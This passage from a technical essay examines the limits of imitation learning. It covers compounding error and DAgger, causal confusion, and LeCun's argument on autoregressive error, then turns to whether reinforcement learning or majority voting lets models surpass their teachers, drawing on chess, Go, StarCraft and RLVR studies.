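JD, the Chinese retailer, reports a similar trend between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours, with over 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations in the training data. JD also evaluated its own results. The agreement makes it more likely that extra human video helps over that range, but it isn't evidence about the step from 100,000 hours to a million, which only Dyna has reported.

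Calling this data "video" also leaves out some of the work that went into it. Dyna's footage comes with tracked hand positions and estimated grasps, and *EgoScale*'s comes with action labels. Both contain much more information than the film of a street or a kitchen that LeCun counts when he says how much video people upload.

### What still goes wrong

Dyna says robots running its previous model already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. gmagazine says suitable jobs are repetitive ones that a robot can do from a fixed position. Reliability drops quickly outside such jobs. Zhang and colleagues gave five robot models 200 demonstrations of folding a T-shirt that began flat on the table, and the best model succeeded in five out of ten attempts.

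New movements seem to be harder for robots than new objects. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) reports that the leading vision-language-action models are good at recognising what an instruction refers to but struggle with physical motions they haven't practised, especially in a new place. A robot that has learned to pick things up may easily find an unfamiliar jar but be unable to unscrew it. A related weakness is that DreamDojo poorly simulates uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving.

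Precision is another problem. Xu and colleagues say that their latent actions capture the general intention of a movement but are too coarse for delicate work. Their model has only 16 codes for actions and uses four of them to describe each second of movement, so it can record little fine detail, such as the exact angle of a wrist.

Their real robot also had more trouble standing a bottle on a plate than unplugging a cable or folding a towel. It could try again if it fumbled the towel or the cable, but it couldn't recover once a slight knock had tipped over the top-heavy bottle.

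## Why does an imitator fail where its teacher would not?

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain very few examples of steering back from the verge. A machine trained on them by behaviour cloning will sooner or later steer slightly wrong and drift towards the verge. The teacher makes small slips too, but knows how to correct them. The machine has seen few such corrections, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

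Compounding error is a kind of distribution shift that the imitator itself causes. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because calling one cat a dog doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

### One mistake or thirty-seven

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in 1% of the situations its teacher gets into, and the task takes 100 steps. If the imitator recovers at once from every mistake, it starts each step in a familiar situation, and the expected number of wrong steps is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

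Now suppose it never recovers, so that every step after the first mistake is wrong too. Step $t$ is right only if the imitator has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has a probability of $0.99^t$. The expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 100 - \frac{0.99\,(1 - 0.99^{100})}{0.01} \approx 100 - 62.8 = 37.2.$$

Both imitators would get the same score on a test that used only the teacher's situations. With a much lower error rate of 0.01%, the imitator that never recovers gets about 0.5 steps wrong over 100 steps and 2 over 200. Doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps, because the imitator has twice as many chances to go wrong and, on average, twice as many steps left when it does.

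Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the imitator, $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $T$ is the number of steps. The bound assumes that no single step can cost more than 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations that the teacher encounters.

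The bound assumes nothing about recovery, so it has to cover the worst case, which is worse than 37 wrong steps. An imitator that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the teacher's situations, also has an average error rate of 1%. If it can't recover, it gets all 100 steps wrong, which is exactly the bound, $100^2 \times 0.01$. Some problems do reach the bound, but it doesn't predict that a typical imitator will do this badly.

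### Asking the teacher about the learner's situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The teacher does the task, and the imitator trains on the recordings.
2. The imitator does the task itself, while the program records every situation it gets into.
3. The teacher says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
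4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program finally keeps whichever imitator does best in a test.

If the imitator drifts towards the verge in step 2, the teacher answers in step 3 that it should steer back, and the next imitator trains on that example. The program keeps the old data because each new imitator gets into somewhat different situations, and the program needs an imitator that can handle all of them.

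Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the error rate in the situations that the imitator gets into by itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The explanation starts with a run in which the imitator drives for a while and then hands over to the teacher. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which the imitator chooses in a situation it reached by its own driving. On average, the imitator and the teacher disagree there with probability $\varepsilon$, and a disagreement makes the run worse by at most $u$. It takes $T$ such moves to get from a run driven entirely by the teacher to one driven entirely by the imitator, so the imitator does at most $uT\varepsilon$ worse than the teacher. The same argument fails for plain cloning, because a low error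 rate in the teacher's situations does not guarantee a low error rate anywhere else.

If the teacher needs five steps to correct a mistake, then $u$ is 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 5 to the total loss. But if a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow quadratically with $T$. DAgger also can't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, which requires a type of model that can handle all the situations in the growing collection.

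Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. After 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed what to do there. Players trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. Letting the teacher take control for part of the practice helped slightly, possibly because the early imitators otherwise filled the data with Mario standing at the same wall.

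The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next one. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. A wrong guess does little harm in this task because the program still receives an image of each letter.

DAgger's main practical drawback is that a teacher has to give the correct action for every situation the imitator is asking about. Old recordings can't provide these answers, and it would be unsafe to put a human driver in every dangerous position that a half-trained car gets into.

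### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail by mistaking an effect of its teacher's action for the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other gets the same image with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings very well. But on the road the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it never starts braking. The second network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

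An imitator can fail where its teacher would not because it relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it. This is called causal confusion. Extra information can therefore harm the imitator, since each added input may be another misleading clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one driving network also received the car's past positions.

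| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but the other driving measures show the same pattern. The network with more information was better at predicting what the teacher did and worse at driving. Engineers who compared the networks only on more of the teacher's recordings would have picked the wrong one.

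Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. An imitator that repeats the previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, but it never drives off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. It also shows why a low error rate can be misleading, because the few errors may come exactly when the action has to change.

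To test the mechanism, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the Pong screen. With the number visible, the imitator predicted actions in unseen recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when it played. More demonstrations eventually made up for the misleading clue in several of their tasks, but not in others.

Their remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then have it play rounds with different subsets and use the total reward to work out which inputs to ignore. This took tens of rounds in two simple control tasks. When the researchers asked a teacher instead, they needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other. But asking the teacher didn't work in the Atari games, and they tried the remedy only in simplified settings where they had added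 the misleading clue themselves. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people were looking to steer the network towards the parts of the image that matter.

### When a long task costs nothing extra

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start instead from the number of demonstrations and work out how good the resulting imitator is guaranteed to be. This changes the result because demonstrations of a longer task are also longer.

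Mistakes that would do great damage over a long run are also easy to catch in a long recording. Suppose training selects from a thousand candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), one of which is the teacher's. A candidate that errs independently on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of matching the teacher throughout a 100-step demonstration, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing so throughout ten. Even if the other 999 candidates all err at this rate, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them matches the teacher in all ten demonstrations.

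For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster, Block and Misra prove that

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The shortfall is how much less reward the imitator earns than its teacher. $R$ is the most reward a run can give, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the task. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn 1, then $R$ equals the length, and the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

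The proof relies on the teacher and the imitator going through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so recordings of the teacher are enough to estimate it. At worst, a disagreement loses the whole reward.

The result applies to behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective, which is also used to pretrain language models. It requires a model that can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly and uses the same network at every step. The penalty for length can return if the model can only match the teacher to within some fixed error rate per step, or if the teacher's choices are partly random. In the second case, asking the teacher questions doesn't generally remove the penalty.

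Most human teachers probably break these conditions, if only because they notice things that the cameras miss. The kart experiment clearly fit them poorly. Its imitator applied a simple linear formula to an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and such a formula probably could not reproduce a person's steering however many laps it trained on.

Foster and colleagues ran tests with a neural network as the teacher and an untrained network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the imitator could represent the teacher. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, performance didn't get worse as the task got longer. It did get worse in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex network. These tests confirm the theory under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often real tasks meet those conditions.

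They also describe cases in which a teacher who answers questions still helps a great deal. For example, the teacher's opening move may be very hard to copy, while a bad opening is easy to correct. An imitator that can ask questions only has to learn the correction.

### When a tiny error grows

Foster's argument depends on the imitator sometimes matching its teacher exactly. That is possible when the choice is whether to press a key, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so an imitator will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, it soon disappears, but if each step enlarges it by 10%, it is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and a deviation of one millimetre has become nearly 14 metres.

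*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the teacher's recordings, with an exponent that grows with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system settles down by itself after a small push and both the teacher and the imitator are smooth and predictable.

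The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands, each with its own teacher. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each teacher's reactions keep its own system steady but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy either teacher. So whatever corrections the imitator learns, they make things worse in at least one of the systems.

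In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning went badly off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions in the way that diffusion models generate video, did better, and it improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the system in between. A stable system settles when left alone, so reacting less often presumably gives errors time to fade. In the long run, taking no action worked better than any of the trained imitators.

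This system was designed to be difficult. Cloning did well on the walking task in Foster's experiments, which also has continuous actions, so exponential growth is possible but does not always happen. Robot engineers already use diffusion policies and have robots choose several actions at a time, usually because people do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues give a reason to use these methods even when the teacher is perfectly consistent.

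Better data can help as well. Simple cloning provably avoids the explosion in errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations and the teacher's reactions keep the system steady. This fits the experience of the MIT researchers behind Mirror, who had to add recordings of recoveries, and it suggests that a teacher who makes small mistakes and corrects them may be better than one who makes none.

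### Does every extra word make an answer worse?

LeCun makes a similar argument against language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from 2024, he says that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is $e$ and the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

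$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun showed the formula again in September 2025, on a slide where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

This argument treats a language model as an imitator that never recovers from a mistake, with tokens in place of steps. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens at that error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. The algebra is correct, as he says, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and every error is permanent.

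LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". Suppose half the tokens are wrong in 2% of a model's answers, and all its other answers are perfect. The average error rate is 1% per token, but 98% of the answers are correct, however long they are.

Permanence matters even more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let $p$ be the chance that a token takes the answer off track and $r$ the chance that a later token brings it back. In a long answer, the chance of being on track at any given point approaches

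$$\frac{r}{p + r}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, this is about 91%, whatever the answer's length. The chance that a model makes no mistakes still falls towards zero as the answer gets longer, but that doesn't matter if it corrects them before it gives the final answer.

Language models that write out their reasoning often go back and change a step. Published text contains few examples of this because authors mostly remove their mistakes before publishing, just as recordings of good drivers rarely show the car near the edge of the road. Reinforcement learning probably helps models learn to correct themselves. Like DAgger, it lets the model practise in situations it has created, but it provides a score instead of a teacher's answer.

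Measurements of $r$ would settle much of the argument. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with the success rates of real models at different lengths, but reports no results yet. Until then, correct long answers are indirect evidence. The Decoder reports that in a debate with LeCun, Adam Brown pointed out that current models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. If a model uses 10,000 tokens on such a problem and gets it right half the time, LeCun's formula implies at most about one fatal error per 14,000 tokens. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or the models correct most of their errors, and in both cases the formula would limit only very long answers in practice.

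Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun, asking whether models might tend toward the truth because it ought to be well represented in their training data. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions that people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. His worry is reasonable, but it concerns unusual questions rather than long answers. By his argument, a model could write ten good pages on a familiar subject and still get a one-line answer to a strange question wrong.

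A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that a long answer may well drift until it is unlike anything in the training data, but that it can still be coherent and true.

LeCun would prefer a system that scores whole answers and improves them before putting them into words. In the interview he accepted that language models can already do something similar by generating many answers and choosing the best, but called this "horribly inefficient". If it works at all, though, the errors aren't fatal, and his objection is about efficiency.

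Recovery depends on something revealing the mistake. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects an invalid step, so the model can try another. No such program catches a wrong date in a biography, so the model may never correct it. But a wrong date doesn't usually make the next paragraph wrong, so in that kind of writing the number of mistakes should grow roughly in proportion to length, as it does for the imitator that recovers at once.

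## Can a learner surpass the people it imitates?

Even an imitator that recovered from every mistake would seem to be only as good as its teacher. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that the problem is more basic, because a model without a goal has nothing that counts as knowledge.

### No goal, no right answer

For Sutton, knowledge is something a learner can check. A chess player who believes that a move wins can play it and find out. Reward defines the right action, so advice from a person is a prior, meaning a guess that experience can confirm or correct. Sutton told Patel, "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth," and he argues that a model trained to predict text has no prior because it has no such test.

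Patel objected that predicting the next token is a goal, and that training compares each guess with what comes next. Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, so it isn't a goal about the world. He also said that the next token represents what the model should do, not how the world will respond. A user's reply doesn't change the model's weights.

His other argument is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods that build in human knowledge tend to lose to methods that improve with more computing power. He speculated that this happens because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He expects language models to be the next example.

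Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts that predicting what a person would say isn't ground truth, but asks whether it helps a model learn from ground truth later. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thinks nobody could have trained them to do this from scratch. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

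Patel also calls imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. This comparison is less convincing because, in pretraining, the model predicts a token and then continues from the one the human wrote. It never has to deal with the consequences of its own choice, which are what Sutton cares about.

The two men also disagree about what a prior has to be. If it is whatever a learner brings to a task, it only has to make useful attempts more common, and doesn't need to be knowledge of the truth. OpenAI's Minecraft agent is a fairly direct test of this, because the same reinforcement learning that found diamonds after cloning achieved almost nothing from a random start. Sutton is right that the cloning formula contains no standard of success, but cloning can still be a useful prior for a learner that gets such a standard later.

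### Go with and without human games

One of the best-known cases of a machine overtaking its human teachers began with imitation. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, began with the rules and random moves. A search program used its network to look ahead, and the network then learned to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

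That score exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used much the same method but started from human games and some hand-made features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting training.

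These results support Sutton on which route produces the stronger program. They also support Patel, who points out that both programs were superhuman and concludes that human data becomes unhelpful once there is enough experience, but isn't necessarily harmful.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from experience. Every game has a clear winner, a computer can play millions of them in days, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that researchers could build AlphaGo because they already knew how each move changes the board. A robot in a kitchen, by contrast, has to learn the effects of its actions.

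### Stronger than any of its teachers

AlphaGo needed self-play to surpass the human players it imitated. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether imitation alone could be enough. They took about a billion games from the chess site Lichess, removed those with players above a chosen rating, and trained small language models to predict the text of the remaining games one character at a time. The models had no board and no list of legal moves. The text included each game's result, but training gave no reward for winning.

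A model that learns only by imitation can become stronger than every player it imitated. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. On the usual rating scale, a 450-point advantage means scoring about 93% of the points.

Suppose in some position each of a thousand players finds the strong move 40% of the time, and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A program that copied these players faithfully would also find the strong move 40% of the time. But the strong move is four times as common as any single mistake, so a program that always chose the most common move would play the strong move every time.

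Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. If the model gives move $a$ the probability $p(a)$, the program plays it with probability

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move about as often as the players did. At 0.5, it chooses the strong move in the example with probability $0.16 / (0.16 + 6 \times 0.01)$, or about 73%. At 0.001, the setting at which the chess models outperformed the players they imitated, the probability is practically 100%.

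Zhang and colleagues prove that a faithful copy can't surpass the best player if each of the $k$ players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Write $R(f_i)$ for the average reward that player $i$ earns, and $\bar{f}$ for the copy, which is a mixture of them all. Then

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. Lowering the temperature gets round this limit by changing the mixture.

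Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. The researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move in a hundred games. The average rose from 37.8% at a temperature of 1 to 40.0% at 0.001, with much larger gains in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the queen, and voting tends to remove that kind of mistake.

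But if 60% of players fall into the same trap, the majority vote will be for the trap every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players vary less in their choices. They did find less variety among better players in common positions, but three groups of players are too few to establish the cause. They also say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

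The voting works because the players were trying to win, which makes good moves more common than any particular bad one. The model benefits from this without having a goal of its own. Sutton's argument leaves out this possibility, but voting only helps where people already get things right more often than they make any one mistake.

### What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

Developers of language models now usually add trial and error after pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks each answer to a maths or coding problem and rewards it only if it is right. This training clearly raises scores. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve anything that the models they started from couldn't.

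They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average success on the first attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

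Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the starting models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. They conclude that current methods make a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, an effect others call sharpening.

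A model with hundreds of attempts could reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on a school maths test. For 24 of them, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning. The coding results are also reassuring, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

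In one of their comparisons, a model trained to copy the written-out solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its own pretrained version with both few and many attempts. So imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve, which reinforcement learning had not done. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where its abilities came from.

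Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even when a model has made real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. One success out of eight suggests a success rate of around 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still narrows the model's range of answers. In their experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth times, its first-attempt score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

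They also found that some problems the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on difficult tests. Since all those attempts were wrong, the training worked by making the failed answers less likely.

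It is hard to say how new these abilities are. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so some solutions that seem new may have been rare ones that became more common. Chen and colleagues' full training method roughly matched the pretrained model's pass@256 on three of four tests. It was clearly better only on AIME 2025, where a gain of ten points amounts to three problems out of 30.

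*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems it solved only occasionally after pretraining, and most of the benefit of the paper's own method comes from preserving that ability. But it holds that a model still needs something else to solve problems it couldn't solve before, such as copying a stronger model or using search and tools. The evidence comes from one family of models and two maths tests.

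Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during its reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every point, which the researchers take as a sign that training hadn't changed the model's reasoning. But consistent detection of arithmetic mistakes is weak evidence about whether a model can find new solutions. The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, about three problems out of 128. The first measurement also came after 200 training steps, so the study could have missed earlier changes.

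The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Sharpening appeared when the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions. Training order can't be the whole explanation, because the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested hadn't had that earlier training either, and reinforcement learning still reduced their coverage at higher numbers of attempts.

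In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what the pretrained model had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve, and an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was also right.

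On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. So reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining if the practice problems are hard but still sometimes solvable.

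Reinforcement learning still needed some relevant examples in pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers put the same kind of arithmetic into a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When problems from the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. When they made up 1%, all of them simple two-operation problems, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

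Experiments on combining skills had similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills, and they often got more than 69% right on each one but did poorly when a problem combined two of them. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had studied worked examples with two linked parts could learn through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five. Without those examples it didn't improve, although it had the separate skills. The paper notes that other researchers have found the opposite. Practising combinations may be part of the remedy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that this also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for a model to combine them.

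On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend abilities a model already has in weak form, but there is little sign that it can create them from nothing. That is close to what Patel needs and goes further than strict sharpening allows. However, the models studied are small, and none is comparable to those now producing research-level mathematics.

### What a failed attempt is worth

Reinforcement learning depends on those weak beginnings because a failure that everyone expected carries very little information. If an attempt can only pass or fail, and passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

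$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000 it is about 0.011 bits, so a learner needs around 88 attempts to get one bit. Patel points out that a language model's attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens long. At 10,000 tokens each, those 88 attempts are 880,000 tokens of work. In pretraining, a model that gave the correct next token a probability of 1/8 would get three bits from that single token, although many of those bits would concern trivial choices of wording.

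A prior learned by copying people lets a learner get more information from each attempt. If it raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, each result provides about 0.47 bits on average, 41 times as much as before. Self-play also makes results more informative, because a program that plays an equal opponent wins about half the time.

The formula counts only what the final result reveals. Sutton told Patel that a learner can use much more of its experience than that. One technique is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner estimates from each situation $s$ how much reward it will get in the end, $V(s)$. After an action leads to reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, it computes

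$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

If taking a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, $\delta$ is 0.2, and the program can reinforce the move at once instead of waiting for the end of the game. The program still has to learn these estimates from the results of real games, but each result then helps with many later decisions. Sutton's other answer is to learn a world model, which a learner can correct after every action, even without a reward.

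The amount of practice a system needs to surpass the people it imitates can vary widely, and DeepMind's AlphaStar needed a lot. It reached the top 0.2% of ranked players of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, and one estimate puts its self-play at 13,300 years of game time. It had started by copying recordings of human games, which was enough to put it above about 84% of players, and DeepMind's researchers found that human data was critical to its later success. Random play in StarCraft almost never leads to a sensible strategy. So AlphaGo Zero's success in learning Go without human games doesn't carry over to every game, even when practice is plentiful.

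EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned simple Atari games from two hours of play each. On the typical game, it scored higher than a human tester who had also practised for about two hours. AlphaStar's total playing time was about 58 million times as long as those two hours. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, so it learns from what happens on the screen as well as from the score. It also trains on the same recorded moments many times.

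Much of the difference comes from the games, since StarCraft requires long-term plans against opponents whose moves are partly hidden. EfficientZero V2 also trains a new network for each game. But it shows that trial and error isn't always as wasteful as the pass-or-fail calculation suggests.

### Learning from experience as a programme

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, describes how to build AI around these ideas. They want agents to learn over years from one continuous stream of actions and observations instead of from short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

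The essay makes an argument and does not report an experiment. Its main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. This is an achievement for learning from experience, but AlphaProof also began with human examples. Sutton himself also treats mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

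Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning while people use them. They told Sequoia Capital that their target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Javed said this is impossible with current technology but might be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency improves only tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so reaching 20 watts in ten years requires that such a system could run on 2,000 watts today.

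The first problem is that a network trained on something new often loses what it knew before. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He proposes giving each connection its own learning speed, so that most barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding new random units that the network can use. In support of the second idea, Sutton and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper that an algorithm called continual backprop keeps a network able to learn new tasks, while ordinary training gradually loses that ability. But losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting, so the result supports only part of the claim.

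They also reject simulation as a substitute for real experience. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulators. Javed replied that teams of engineers have to keep comparing those simulators with real roads and correcting them, and he would rather have the agent learn and correct its own simulator. Sutton said, with some hesitation, that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it, but EfficientZero V2 and its predecessors do both. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He said no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as thinking of a journey as a flight between two cities instead of millions of small movements.

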